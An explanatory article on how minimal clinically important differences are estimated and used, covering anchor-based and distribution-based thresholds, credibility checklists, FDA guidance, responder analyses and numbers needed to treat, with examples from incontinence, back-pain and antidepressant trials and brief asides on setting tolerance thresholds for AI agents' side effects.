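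Vach and Saxer do not yet recommend the method that passed. Their requirement is only a minimum, and a rule that always set the MCID at 10 points would also meet it. Researchers still need to test how accurately the new method recovers a known threshold. Scores also contain random error. In a study where most patients improved a lot, someone with a small measured gain has probably improved by more than that, and is therefore more likely to report an improvement. *C* and *B* could then differ between treatments even if patients judge real changes in the same way.

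Results in the incontinence review fit the simulations. Nipa and colleagues (2023) used the same 21-point questionnaire, the same global rating and the same category of slight improvement in two trials. After one year the threshold was 4.7 points in a trial of surgery (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 6.1) and 1.7 in a trial of pelvic-floor exercises (1.0 to 2.5). Surgery probably changed scores more, but the patients in the two trials may also have differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

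The same problem could affect a threshold for AI agents. If a developer based its estimate of how much disturbance users mind on their experience with one careless agent, the estimate could partly reflect how careless that agent was.

### A checklist for credibility

Published estimates can have many faults, so Devji and colleagues built a checklist to help readers choose between them. They based it on 41 methods articles and their own experience, then revised it after testing it with experts and likely users. Five criteria apply to every anchor-based estimate, and four more apply when the anchor is a global rating of change.

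They also tested whether pairs of trained raters, working separately, gave the same answers. The table reports their agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Criterion | Reason for it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The patient answers both the questionnaire and the anchor, or a proxy does if the patient cannot | The threshold should rest on the patient's view | 0.80 |
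| Patients can easily understand the anchor, and it is relevant to them | The anchor is what gives the score a meaning | 0.70 |
| The anchor correlates well with the questionnaire | They should measure the same or similar things | 0.90 |
| The estimate is precise | Either end of its confidence interval should lead to the same conclusion about a treatment | 0.80 |
| The chosen category or comparison is a small but important difference | A larger step gives a threshold that is not minimal | 0.74 |
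| The time between the two assessments is suitable | Memory gets worse over months | 0.94 |
| The rating correlates with the follow-up score | A true rating of change should partly reflect the present state | Not tested |
| The rating correlates with the starting score | This suggests that patients took their earlier state into account | Not tested |
| The rating correlates appreciably more with the change than with the follow-up score | Otherwise it probably reflects only the present state | Not tested |

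The first criterion has a yes-or-no answer. Each of the others has two positive answers, two negative answers, and an option for papers that give too little information to judge. That option counts towards low credibility, as the negative answers do. Devji and colleagues could not test the last three criteria because at most 12 studies in their sample reported the necessary correlations.

Devji and colleagues regarded a kappa of 0.7 as good agreement between raters, and every criterion they could test reached it. But each rater had extracted data from at least 30 studies, and people with less training may agree less often. Agreement between raters doesn't show that highly rated estimates are closer to the truth. Devji and colleagues had not formally validated the checklist, although in other work they found that its criteria explained part of the variation between estimates.

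The checklist also does little to guard against the problem that Vach and Saxer identified, because reviewers have to consider whether the statistical method produces a small difference, but not whether its result would shift with a more effective treatment. For the weight-loss study, Devji and colleagues recommended the best cut-off method, which was later one of the two most sensitive to such a shift in the simulations.

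### Applying the checklist to 78 estimates

Barbosa-Silva and colleagues used the checklist on all 78 anchor-based estimates in their incontinence review, which came from ten studies, and rated every one as having low credibility. (Their conclusion mentions 65 such estimates, but their results count 78.)

For all 78 estimates, the patients had answered both the questionnaire and the anchor themselves, and for 75 the anchor was understandable. But 61 estimates did not meet the standard for precision, and for 42 the anchor category did not represent a small but important difference. For 24 estimates the studies did not report how well the anchor correlated with the questionnaire, and for 52 they mentioned only a general correlation of at least 0.3. The reviewers judged the interval between assessments too long for 63 estimates, usually because it exceeded two or three months.

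The ratings were uniform partly because of the reviewers' own rule. Devji and colleagues had deliberately provided no total score, because the importance of each criterion depends on context. Barbosa-Silva and colleagues therefore decided that a single negative answer was enough for a rating of low credibility, and they acknowledge that readers might find this arbitrary. The rule gives an estimate with one fault the same rating as an estimate with seven. But most of the 78 estimates would have been rated low even if the rule had required two faults. Of the 78, 61 were imprecise and 63 had long intervals, so at least 46 had both faults.

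The reviewers had also planned to combine the estimates into one value for each questionnaire. They gave this up because the studies differed too much in their anchors, questionnaires and patients.

### Ranges and regions

One response is to keep using thresholds but choose among them more carefully. A trialist with five candidates can discard those with unsuitable anchors or long intervals and keep the best one or two. This works only if some candidates are reasonably sound. A trialist using the reviewers' ratings would find no such candidates for incontinence questionnaires.

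The FDA asks companies for a range instead of a single value. It expects different methods to give different answers, and recommends using several anchors and giving more weight to the better ones. The range should be wider when anchors or studies disagree, or when the link between anchor and score is weak. In one of its examples, three analyses put the threshold for a 20-point measure of functioning at 3 to 5 points. If the whole confidence interval for the treatment's effect lies above 5, the FDA considers this strong evidence that the average effect is meaningful. (Whether a threshold based on individual patients can be used to judge an average is a separate dispute.) A company that wants to count responders still has to choose a single threshold before the trial, and any choice will misclassify some patients.

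Vach and Saxer suggest replacing the threshold with a curve that shows the probability that a patient with a given change will say they have improved. In the invented example, the probability is 50% for a gain of 4.5 points and about 77% for a gain of 9 points. Readers can then see how much difference a larger gain makes, which a pass-or-fail threshold would hide.

The FDA also describes an approach based on what the scores themselves mean. Researchers ask patients how severe their current or recent symptoms are, so patients don't have to remember how they felt months ago. Researchers then use the answers to divide the scale into regions such as "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". In the FDA's illustration, each region covers about 5 points of a 20-point scale. In another method, called bookmarking, patients, carers or clinicians set the boundaries by sorting descriptions of patients'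 experiences into the same categories.

At the 2025 workshop, the FDA used invented data to show how a company could interpret a trial in this way. In the example, 80 people divided a 24-point symptom scale into regions by bookmarking, and a separate trial of 250 patients compared a drug with placebo. After a year, the drug group's average score was 5.6 points better than the placebo group's. The result is much easier to understand as percentages. A patient on the drug had a 73% chance of having no symptoms or only mild ones, compared with 15% on placebo.

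One patient can still move into a new region by gaining a single point, while another gains 4 points and stays in the same region. The data can also be sparse. In the workshop's second example, only 6 of 180 invented patients reported no symptoms, which is not much evidence for where "none" ends and "mild" begins. Someone also still has to decide whether moving by one region is important, and the FDA wants companies to ask patients or their carers.

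The workshop spent a two-hour session on regions, but the FDA told participants that neither approach was necessarily better than the other. Its guidance on the subject is also unfinished. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), published in October 2025, is final guidance on selecting and developing measures. According to the FDA's overview of the series, methods for defining meaningful change belong in a separate document on trial endpoints. That document is a draft from April 2023. FDA (2026) slides presented on 16 April 2026 still listed it as a draft, and a news search covering July to early December 2026 found no final version.

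The draft deals mostly with benefits. The FDA says companies can use the same kinds of measures for harms that patients feel, but that judging a treatment's risks may require "additional considerations".

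## Can a threshold be read from the spread or reliability of scores?

Anchor-based methods need a second judgement to compare with the scores, and many datasets don't contain one. With distribution-based methods, researchers calculate the threshold from the scores alone, using how widely the scores vary between patients or how much random error they contain. This is quick, but comparing a change with either quantity doesn't show whether the change matters to anyone.

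### The four calculations

Suppose scores on a questionnaire have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, meaning that 84% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between patients. The other 16% is random error, such as when a patient ticks a different box after a bad night's sleep.

The simplest threshold is a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, usually a half:

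0.5 × *SD* = 0.5 × 10 = 5 points

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested, as a rule of thumb, that 0.2 of a standard deviation is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Some researchers therefore prefer a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3 for a minimal difference.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical random error in one person's score:

*SEM* = *SD* × √(1 − *reliability*) = 10 × √0.16 = 4 points

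If a patient whose health stayed the same filled in the questionnaire many times, about two-thirds of the scores would fall within 4 points of their average. Researchers can estimate reliability from how closely the answers to different questions correlate in one sitting, or by giving the questionnaire twice to patients whose health is stable. De Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006), in *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, prefer the repeated test because measuring a change in score always takes two sittings.

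A change contains more error than a single score, since the starting score and the follow-up score each contribute some. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the change is √2 times the SEM, or 5.7 points. The minimal detectable change (MDC) marks the range that would contain 95% of the changes in patients whose health stayed the same:

*MDC* = 1.96 × √2 × *SEM* = 11.1 points

Psychologists use the same arithmetic to judge one patient at a time. The reliable change index (RCI) divides a patient's change by its typical error:

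*RCI* = (follow-up score − starting score) / (√2 × *SEM*)

A patient who goes from 40 to 48 has an index of 8/5.7, or 1.4. The usual cut-off is 1.96, which corresponds to the same 11.1 points. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index*, a 2024 paper, quotes the original description of a change of at least that size as "unlikely to occur without actual change". *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, also from 2024, lists looser cut-offs for researchers who can accept less certainty. A cut-off of 1.65 lowers the requirement to 9.3 points, and one of 0.994 to 5.6. At 0.994, about a third of patients whose health had not changed would count as better or worse.

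| Statistic | Value in the example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 5 points | How large is the change compared with the differences between patients? |
| Standard error of measurement | 4 points | How far is one score likely to be from the patient's true score? |
| Minimal detectable change | 11.1 points | How much must one patient's score change before random error is an unlikely explanation? |
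| Reliable change index | 1.4 for a gain of 8 points | Is this patient's change larger than random error would normally produce? |

None of these questions is about importance. Psychologists who use the reliable change index often add a separate requirement for importance. Hays (2004), in *Is the Minimally Important Difference Really 0.50 of a Standard Deviation?*, quotes a definition that also requires a patient's score to move from the range typical of people who function poorly to the range typical of people who function well.

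The choice of distribution-based statistic can affect the threshold more than the choice between anchor-based estimators. *Patient-reported questionnaires in MS rehabilitation* presents several such statistics as estimates of the minimal important difference for a multiple sclerosis questionnaire. For the total score, 0.2 of a standard deviation gives 6 points, the standard error of measurement gives 16 and the minimal detectable change gives 44.

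### The evidence for half a standard deviation

The case for half a standard deviation is that it is close to most thresholds researchers had estimated in other ways, usually with anchors. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, reviewed 38 studies that had estimated an MCID and reported enough data to convert it into standard deviations. All but six gave estimates close to a half. The average estimate was 0.495, with a standard deviation of 0.155. According to de Vet and colleagues, the pattern held for both disease-specific and general health questionnaires, regardless of how many answers each question offered. If it held everywhere, researchers could estimate the threshold from the spread of scores without an anchor study.

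Norman and colleagues attributed the pattern to limits in people's ability to tell levels apart. In experiments, people judging the loudness of sounds or the saltiness of tastes can reliably distinguish only about seven levels. Patients may likewise notice a change in their health only when it reaches about a seventh of the possible range. That change equals half a standard deviation if patients are spread evenly over seven levels, because the standard deviation is then exactly two levels. If most patients are near the middle of the scale, the standard deviation is smaller, and one level is more than half of it.

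In *Simple as possible?*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, Beaton (2003) questioned whether one figure could be universal when other researchers thought the threshold depended on context. Beaton also worried that averages could obscure individual patients. The review discussed using the threshold for individuals, but 43 of its 56 effect sizes came from methods that start with a group of patients who have changed a little, and the group's average can conceal large differences between its members.

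A year later, Farivar, Liu and Hays (2004), in *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, went back to the original studies and recalculated the estimates. They got a median of 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the review's own figures. The averages for each questionnaire in each study ranged from 0.11 to 2.31, and a quarter were 0.31 or lower. (The 2.31 is doubtful, because the original study reported no standard deviation and Farivar and colleagues borrowed one from another study.)

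They also objected to some of the studies in the review. One had measured how far patients could walk in six minutes, which is not a questionnaire score. Two had not estimated a threshold. For one of these, the review's figure was the existing threshold of half a point per question divided by the standard deviation in a new sample, so it could not count as new evidence.

In about ten other studies, the change may have been more than minimal. One studied people with AIDS who had become "better or much better", and another studied 19 people with rhinitis who had just seen an allergist and started new medication. In a lecture on the dispute, *An Overview of Minimally Important Difference Estimation in Health-Related Quality of Life*, Hays (2004) compared the problem to measuring how much physical function people lose when something hits them. Being hit by a bicycle causes more than a minimal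 loss, and being hit by a rock would be closer to the minimum.

Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich replied that the recalculation confirmed their result. They understood their critics to be arguing for a threshold of about 0.3 standard deviations, but the published reanalysis gives that figure only for preference instruments, which assign a value to a person's overall health. On one of these, the Quality of Well-Being Scale, the suggested threshold is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.10. Farivar and colleagues proposed no other constant for the remaining questionnaires. They recommended that researchers use several anchors, all representing minimal change, and report a range.

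The reply is fair about the typical value, since 0.42 and 0.48 are close. But the variation matters to a researcher who needs a threshold for one questionnaire. By the review's own figures, estimates within two standard deviations of the average run from about 0.2 to 0.8, or from 2 to 8 points on the example questionnaire. Farivar and colleagues also cite a trial of 693 people with rheumatoid arthritis, in which researchers compared five anchors with a general health questionnaire called the SF-36. The minimal change ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 of a standard deviation, depending on the anchor and the aspect of health.

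Reading a threshold from the spread of scores can give the wrong answer, as it does for the heart-failure questionnaire. The questionnaire's usual threshold of 5 points was only 0.21 of a standard deviation among the patients in the finerenone trial. A threshold of half a standard deviation would have been 12 points.

One defence is that several methods agree. *Practical guidelines for assessing the clinical significance* (2003) found no single best technique but described it as encouraging that all those it reviewed suggested about half a standard deviation. But some agreement of this kind follows from the formulas. The standard error of measurement equals half a standard deviation whenever reliability is 0.75, so the two are not independent evidence.

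### Detectable and important changes

de Vet and colleagues make a more basic objection. If half a standard deviation is the limit of what people can discriminate, then it is a threshold for noticing a change, and patients can notice a change without considering it important. The standard error of measurement is further still from importance, because it describes random error in the scores. Terwee and colleagues likewise regard both statistics as measures of error that add useful context to an MCID but cannot replace it.

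A change that a patient notices may be too small to detect from that patient's scores. Hays puts the reliability of most scales with several questions between 0.70 and 0.90, which makes the minimal detectable change 0.9 to 1.5 standard deviations. Detecting a change of half a standard deviation in one patient would require a reliability of about 0.97. Hays calculated that one person's SF-36 score must change by 0.62 to 1.33 standard deviations, depending on the scale, for the change to be statistically significant.

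Improving the questionnaire would lower the minimal detectable change without altering what patients care about. If a longer version of the example questionnaire had half as much random error, its minimal detectable change would fall from 11.1 points to about 5.5. A patient who thought a gain of 8 points worthwhile would still think so, but the gain could be distinguished from random error only with the longer version.

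Farivar and colleagues wrote that an important change must be larger for an individual than for a group, because individual measurements contain more error. In a reply that Hays quotes, Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich argued that if someone wants to lose five pounds, it is irrelevant how much their weight varies from day to day. That seems right, and it is a good argument for keeping detection and importance apart. But it also counts against using the standard error of measurement as a threshold of importance, because a less reliable bathroom scale would have a larger standard error and the dieter would still want to lose five pounds.

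Some anchor-based thresholds are close to one standard error of measurement. De Vet and colleagues describe a comparison by Wyrwich, who co-wrote the 2003 review. The threshold was about one standard error in studies of chronic lung disease, heart failure and asthma, but 2.3 or 2.6 standard errors in studies of back, neck and leg problems. The two groups of researchers used different estimators, but they also defined importance differently. Those studying lung and heart disease counted patients who felt a little or somewhat better, while the others generally required a larger improvement. The threshold was therefore close to one standard error when researchers used the smallest changes that patients reported, which may be little more than the smallest they could notice.

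### The same change in two samples

Half a standard deviation also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a trial admits only patients with similar symptoms, while a clinic takes everyone. Both use the example questionnaire, with the same random error.

| | Trial with strict entry rules | Clinic open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 20 |
| Reliability | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Half a standard deviation | 5 | 10 |
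| Standard error of measurement | 4 | 4 |
| Minimal detectable change | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Does a gain of 7 points exceed half a standard deviation? | Yes | No |

A patient who gains 7 points meets the threshold in the trial but not in the clinic, even though the patient's answers and health are the same in both, because scores vary more among the clinic's patients. If a developer applied this rule to AI agents, an agent whose side effects varied widely in size would get a more lenient threshold than one whose side effects were similar in size.

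The standard error of measurement stays the same because a more varied sample has a higher reliability, which offsets the larger standard deviation. This offset occurs only if researchers estimate the reliability and the standard deviation in the same kind of sample. If the clinic used the trial's reliability of 0.84, it would calculate a standard error of 8 points and a minimal detectable change of 22.

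A threshold of half a standard deviation depends on the sample by definition. Anchor-based estimates can also shift with the sample, as Vach and Saxer showed in simulations, but those shifts come from particular estimators, and researchers can look for better ones.

Distribution-based methods give the same threshold for improvement and deterioration. Ousmen, Touraine and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference*, question this because studies often find a larger threshold for deterioration. For social functioning in a breast cancer trial, for example, *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients* reports anchor-based thresholds of 9 points for improvement and 12 for deterioration. Half a standard deviation was 11.8 points, which fits deterioration but is too strict for improvement.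 Half a standard deviation was still a better guide than the objections might suggest, because most thresholds for within-group change on the trial's other scales were between 0.3 and 0.5 of a standard deviation.

### A check on random error

Few researchers rely on these statistics alone. Ousmen and colleagues reviewed 46 studies that estimated thresholds for cancer patients. Forty used a distribution-based method, and 36 of those calculated half the standard deviation of the starting scores. But all but three of the 46 studies used an anchor.

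One reason to calculate both is to check whether a questionnaire is precise enough to detect an important change in one patient. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* goes further and argues that an anchor-based threshold should never be smaller than a statistically significant change in an individual. This would protect against counting random error as improvement, but it would also have a drawback.

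Suppose patients consider 5 points important on the example questionnaire, and its errors follow a normal distribution. With a threshold of 5 points, about 19% of patients whose health had not changed would appear to have improved. Raising the threshold to 11.1 points would reduce that to 2.5%. But among patients who had truly gained 8 points, the share whose measured gain exceeded the threshold would fall from 70% to 29%. The better threshold depends on whether missing a real improvement is worse than reporting a false one.

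*Score interpretation thresholds*, a 2026 study of a thyroid cancer questionnaire, distinguishes the threshold for important change from the threshold for detectable change. Clinicians should treat a patient's change as suggestive, not confirmed, if it exceeds only the threshold for important change. A change that exceeds only the threshold for detectable change is probably real but may not matter to the patient.

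The study also describes a limit that comes from the answer format. Each question has four possible answers, which researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale with *k* questions, the smallest change that one patient can show is

100 / (3 × *k*) points

If the scale has a single question, the smallest possible change in a patient's score is 33 points. A threshold of 10 points may be useful for comparing group averages on such a scale, but any patient whose answer changes at all has passed it.

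*Comparison of five definitions of meaningful change on patient-reported outcomes*, another 2026 study, gives some support to half a standard deviation as a practical tool. It used four cancer trials of treatments known to affect patients' scores to compare how well the five definitions detected those effects. Half a standard deviation performed best or tied for best in 9 of 20 comparisons, an anchor-based definition in 8, and the reliable change index in 4. This shows that the rule is sensitive to real effects, though patients might still regard some of those changes as unimportant.

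### A fallback when there is no anchor

Some data don't allow an anchor-based estimate. *Development and validation of machine learning models for predicting rehabilitation non-response* used routine records of patients recovering from knee replacement, which contained no global rating of change. The researchers said they would have preferred an anchor, but they set the threshold at 0.2 of the standard deviation of patients' changes in score and repeated the analysis with half the standard deviation of admission scores.

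They chose 0.2 because they wanted a small change, not a moderate one. An earlier study had also found that 0.2 or a third of the standard deviation of change agreed more closely with anchor-based estimates than stricter rules did. So even researchers who accept the fallback have to choose a fraction, and the evidence does not consistently favour a half. They also have to choose between the spread of scores and the spread of changes, which can differ considerably. If starting and follow-up scores each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 6.3.

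Reviewers who combine published trials may not have each patient's data, which they need to compare scores with an anchor. They can often still calculate a distribution-based threshold from the published averages and standard deviations. *Initial estimates of the minimal clinically important difference*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a questionnaire about nerve pain, used a distribution-based method for this reason.

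It also warns against calculating the threshold from the trial it will be used to judge. If a trial's result is statistically significant, a threshold calculated from that trial will often be smaller than the effect, so exceeding it adds little information about whether the effect is important. Taking the threshold from a pilot study or earlier research reduces this problem, although the threshold still comes from the spread of scores.

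## Can a threshold for one patient judge an average effect across many?

Reviewers often judge a treatment by comparing the difference between the average scores of a trial's two groups with an MCID from an earlier study. If the difference is smaller than the MCID, they may call the treatment's effect unimportant. But most MCIDs describe how much one patient's score has to change before that patient feels better, and it isn't obvious that the same number should apply to a difference between averages. Long disputes about antidepressants and a drug for Alzheimer's disease depend partly on this question.

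### Changes in one person and differences between groups

When a patient starts an antidepressant, their score may improve because of the drug, because they expect to feel better, because the episode was ending anyway, or because their first score was unusually bad. If they then report feeling "a little better", the rating reflects all of these. A placebo-controlled trial isolates the drug's contribution by subtracting the average change on placebo, so the difference between groups is usually much smaller than the change patients experience, as it was in the finerenone trial.

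No patient can feel the difference between the drug and the placebo, since nobody takes both over the same period. But patients can compare themselves with each other, and some researchers have based thresholds on these comparisons. Devji, Carrasco-Labra and Guyatt (2020) describe this method in *Mind the methods of determining minimal important differences*. It defines the MCID as the difference in score between patients who rate themselves a little better off than another patient and those who rate themselves about the same. According to *Interpreting treatment effects in randomised trials*, such comparisons gave the same half-point threshold as patients' ratings of their own change. This is some reason to apply an MCID to the difference between two people, but an average over hundreds of people may not describe any of them.

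### Averages that could hide large gains

Guyatt and colleagues made this argument in the same 1998 article. Suppose a treatment improves the average score by 0.25 points per question, when the smallest important change is 0.5. Every patient may have gained 0.25, or a quarter of them may have gained 1.0, a moderate benefit on this scale, while the rest gained nothing. In the second case, a doctor would have to treat four patients for one to benefit, which is a number needed to treat (NNT) of 4. Guyatt and colleagues considered this impressive, because doctors often treat 25 to 50 patients to prevent one adverse event.

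They proposed estimating the NNT by counting the patients whose gains pass the MCID. In one example, 140 people with asthma took salmeterol, salbutamol and a placebo in turn. The researchers compared each patient's score on salmeterol with their score on one of the other two treatments. They counted the patients who did better on salmeterol by at least 0.5 points and subtracted those who did worse by at least 0.5. On the questions about daily activities, salmeterol's average advantage over placebo was less than 0.5 points, but the NNT was 2.9.

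Their other example was harder, because each of the 78 patients with chronic lung disease received either a rehabilitation programme or ordinary care, not both. Guyatt and colleagues had to estimate how each patient would have fared in the other group, and they assumed that the two outcomes were independent. This is odd, since a patient who does badly with rehabilitation would probably have done badly without it. For breathlessness, the assumption implies that 45% of patients did better because of rehabilitation and 20% would have done better with ordinary care. The NNT of 4.2 comes from the difference between these figures.

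A simpler calculation shows how a small average turns into a count of responders. Suppose changes in score follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the average change is 0 for the controls and 0.25 for the treated patients. With an MCID of 0.5, the shares that pass are

controls: 1 − Φ(0.5) = 31%

treated patients: 1 − Φ(0.5 − 0.25) = 40%

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. The difference is 9.3 percentage points, so there is one extra responder for about every 11 patients treated. A reader who learns that the average gain was half the MCID may dismiss the treatment, while a reader who sees only the NNT may want to prescribe it.

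### The same figures from a uniform gain

In that calculation, every treated patient gained exactly 0.25 points from the treatment, half the MCID. The extra responders would have gained between 0.25 and 0.5 points anyway, and the treatment pushed their scores past the threshold. It would be a mistake to count them as people to whom the treatment gave an important benefit.

The table compares this with two other ways the same average could arise. In each row, the average gain from treatment is 0.25 points and 30.9% of the controls pass the MCID. The calculations assume that a patient's gain from treatment is unrelated to how the patient would have done without it.

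| Effect of the treatment | Patients who truly gain at least 0.5 from it | Treated patients who pass the MCID | Patients treated for each extra responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.25 | 0% | 40.1% | 10.8 |
| A quarter gain 1.0 and the rest gain nothing | 25% | 40.4% | 10.4 |
| Two-fifths gain 1.0 and the rest lose 0.25 | 40% | 41.3% | 9.6 |

The share of patients with an important benefit ranges from none to 40%, but the responder counts are almost the same. The counts are also wrong for the case Guyatt and colleagues had in mind, where one patient in four gains 1.0 point but counting responders would give an estimate of one in ten.

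The spread of scores gives some information. If a quarter of the patients gained 1.0, the standard deviation in the treated group would rise from 1 to 1.09. But a trial would need roughly 1,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a small rise.

The statistician Stephen Senn made the general objection in *Individual response to treatment* (2004). If 700 of 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction succeed with a new treatment on their one attempt, the treatment may work every time for 70% of them, or 70% of the time for all of them. A single attempt can't distinguish these possibilities. Similarly, if 24 of 32 asthma patients breathe out at least 200 ml more on one drug than on another, one trial can't establish that those 24 are responders. If the trial were repeated, the same 24 might reach the threshold again. But if every patient had the same 75% chance of reaching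 it, only about 18 would do so both times.

Random variation can also hide an effect that exceeds the threshold. Senn supposes that a drug improves every patient's breathing by exactly 250 ml, when 200 ml is the smallest important difference. If each measurement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 100 ml, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or 141 ml. The threshold is then 50/141, or 0.35, standard deviations below the average, and 36% of the patients will appear to miss it. To learn whether patients differ in their response, researchers have to give each patient both treatments more than once, which drug companies rarely do.

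Senn's objection also counts against dismissing a small average effect too quickly. Comparing the average with a patient's threshold makes sense if every patient gained the same amount, but if the effect was uneven, some patients may have gained a lot despite the small average. An ordinary trial usually can't show which is the case.

### Misreadings of the number needed to treat

Even when the outcome is an event such as healing, people often take the NNT to show how many patients a drug helps. *Personal perils* (Senn, 2018) criticises a comment in *Nature* that used NNTs this way. The comment argued that each of America's ten best-selling drugs helps only a minority of its users, from one in 25 for the heartburn drug esomeprazole to one in four for the arthritis drug Humira.

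One trial behind these figures compared two drugs for damage to the gullet caused by stomach acid. After eight weeks, 92.1% of patients had healed on esomeprazole and 87.3% on pantoprazole, a difference of 4.8 percentage points and an NNT of 21. That NNT is consistent with at least two patterns. Everyone who heals on pantoprazole might also heal on esomeprazole, in which case doctors might as well give everyone esomeprazole. Or 12.7% of patients might heal only on esomeprazole and 7.9% only on pantoprazole, in which case doctors could heal everyone if a test showed which drug each patient needed. The NNT also depends on timing, because at four weeks the difference was 8.7 points, for an NNT of about 12.

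In a comment on the essay, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland added that the NNT gives only the minimum share of patients who did better on esomeprazole. That share must be at least 4.8%, but it could be much higher.

### Information lost in counting responders

Sorting patients into responders and non-responders also discards most of the information in their scores. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* gives the example of a trial that counts a weight loss of at least 5% as a response. Patients who lose 4.9% and 5.1% are put in different categories, although the difference between them hardly matters, while patients who lose 5.1% and 20% are put in the same one.

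Counting responders discards information, so trials that do it need more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the worked example, a trial needs about 250 patients in each group if it compares averages and about 410 if it counts responders. Senn (2003) complained that regulators were nevertheless writing responder analyses into their guidelines, often citing clinical relevance.

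The extra share of responders may not depend much on what patients consider important. *The Relation Between the Minimally Important Difference and Patient Benefit* (2009) used simulated normal distributions to vary both the size of a treatment's effect and the MCID. The effect's size in standard deviations almost determined the extra share of responders, and the MCID made little difference. In the worked example, the extra share was 9.9, 9.9, 9.3 and 8.2 percentage points at thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

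When a treatment is very effective, a stricter threshold for benefit can make it appear to benefit more people. If the average gain is 1.5 standard deviations, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 standard deviations raises the difference between the groups from 43 to 55 percentage points, because the stricter threshold excludes more controls than treated patients. The paper recommends judging group differences by their size in standard deviations and using the MCID only for individual patients. This avoids the paradox but brings back the problem with distribution-based thresholds, because an effect's size in standard deviations doesn't show whether it matters.

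Researchers who defend responder analysis argue that averages can be just as misleading. *Longitudinal Numbers-Needed-To-Treat (NNT) for Achieving Various Levels of Analgesic Response and Improvement*, a study of painkillers for an inflammatory disease of the spine, found that patients' responses tended towards the extremes. The drug company Merck, which makes one of the painkillers, sponsored the study. If most patients improve a lot or hardly at all, few resemble the average, which is a good reason to publish more than the average. But this pattern doesn't show that the drug caused the large improvements, since some patients' pain might have eased without it.

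A trial can publish the whole distribution of patients' results instead of choosing a cut-off. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that trials of painkillers often count patients whose pain falls by 30%, which patients regard as moderately important, or by 50%, which they regard as very important. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so more trials now include a curve for each group showing the share of patients who reached each level of improvement. Readers can then apply any threshold they like, though they still can't tell which patients improved because of the drug.

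### One back-pain trial, two verdicts

Reporting responders instead of averages can reverse the impression a trial gives. The UK BEAM trial compared good ordinary care with exercise, spinal manipulation and a combination of the two in 1,334 people with back pain. Patients' disability scores ran from 0 to 24. The trial's designers had aimed to detect a difference of 2.5 points between groups. A panel of experts later chose 5 points as an important change for one patient. After three months the largest average benefit was 1.87 points, and critics argued this was too small to matter.

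Froud, Eldridge and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the number needed to treat from continuous outcomes*, counted the patients who improved by at least 5 points. Manipulation alone produced an average benefit of only 1.57 points, but 44% of patients who received it reached the threshold, compared with 24% of those who received ordinary care, or about one extra patient for every five treated.

The arithmetic of the worked example explains part of this contrast, but perhaps not all of it. The spreads and correlations that Froud and colleagues report imply that the changes in score had a standard deviation of about 4.5. If those changes were normally distributed, a uniform gain of 1.57 points would have raised the share of responders from 24% to about 36%, rather than the observed 44%. This hints that some patients gained more than others. The evidence is weak, because many patients started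 with low scores, which limited how far they could improve, and about a quarter of the three-month questionnaires were missing or incomplete.

The trial also contradicts a rule of thumb from *Improving the interpretation of quality of life evidence in meta-analyses* (Johnston, Thorlund and colleagues, 2010), which divides the average effect by the MCID. If the result is above 1, many patients may gain important benefits, and if it is between 0.5 and 1, an appreciable number may. Below 0.5, it becomes progressively less likely that an appreciable number will. The ratio for manipulation was only 0.31, yet a fifth more of the patients passed the threshold. Johnston and colleagues call their guide somewhat arbitrary, and it can't be reliable because it leaves out the spread of the scores.

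Froud and colleagues also tried to find a threshold for getting worse, but the method gave a nonsensical answer because patients who said their backs had deteriorated had, on average, slightly better scores than at the start. The researchers had to use the 5-point threshold for improvement instead, which is a poor basis for judging harm.

### Antidepressants and the three-point criterion

Trials of antidepressants usually measure depression on the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician scores symptoms such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The common 17-question version runs from 0 to 52, and higher scores are worse. In its guidance on treating depression in the UK, the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) counted a drug's advantage over placebo as clinically significant if it was at least 3 points, or 0.50 standard deviations. The criterion applied to differences between groups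 from the start.

Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (*Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, 2008) applied the criterion to trials that drug companies had submitted to the FDA. They used a freedom of information request to include unpublished results, because companies tend to publish their successes. In 35 trials of four drugs, with 5,133 patients, scores improved by an average of 9.60 points on the drugs and 7.80 on placebo. The difference of 1.80 points, or 0.32 standard deviations, was statistically significant but met neither version of NICE's criterion.

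The drugs met the criterion only in trials where patients' starting scores averaged above 28, which indicates very severe depression. Kirsch and colleagues attributed this to a weaker response to placebo among such patients, not a stronger response to the drugs. Fountoulakis, Veroniki and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the same data with other statistical methods in *No role for initial severity on the efficacy of antidepressants* and rejected the link with severity.

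Ten years after Kirsch's analysis, a much larger one found nearly the same average effect but reached a more favourable conclusion. Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, combined 522 trials with 116,477 patients. They used a network meta-analysis, which also includes trials that compare drugs with each other and so can rank drugs that no trial has compared directly. All 21 drugs did better than placebo, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations.

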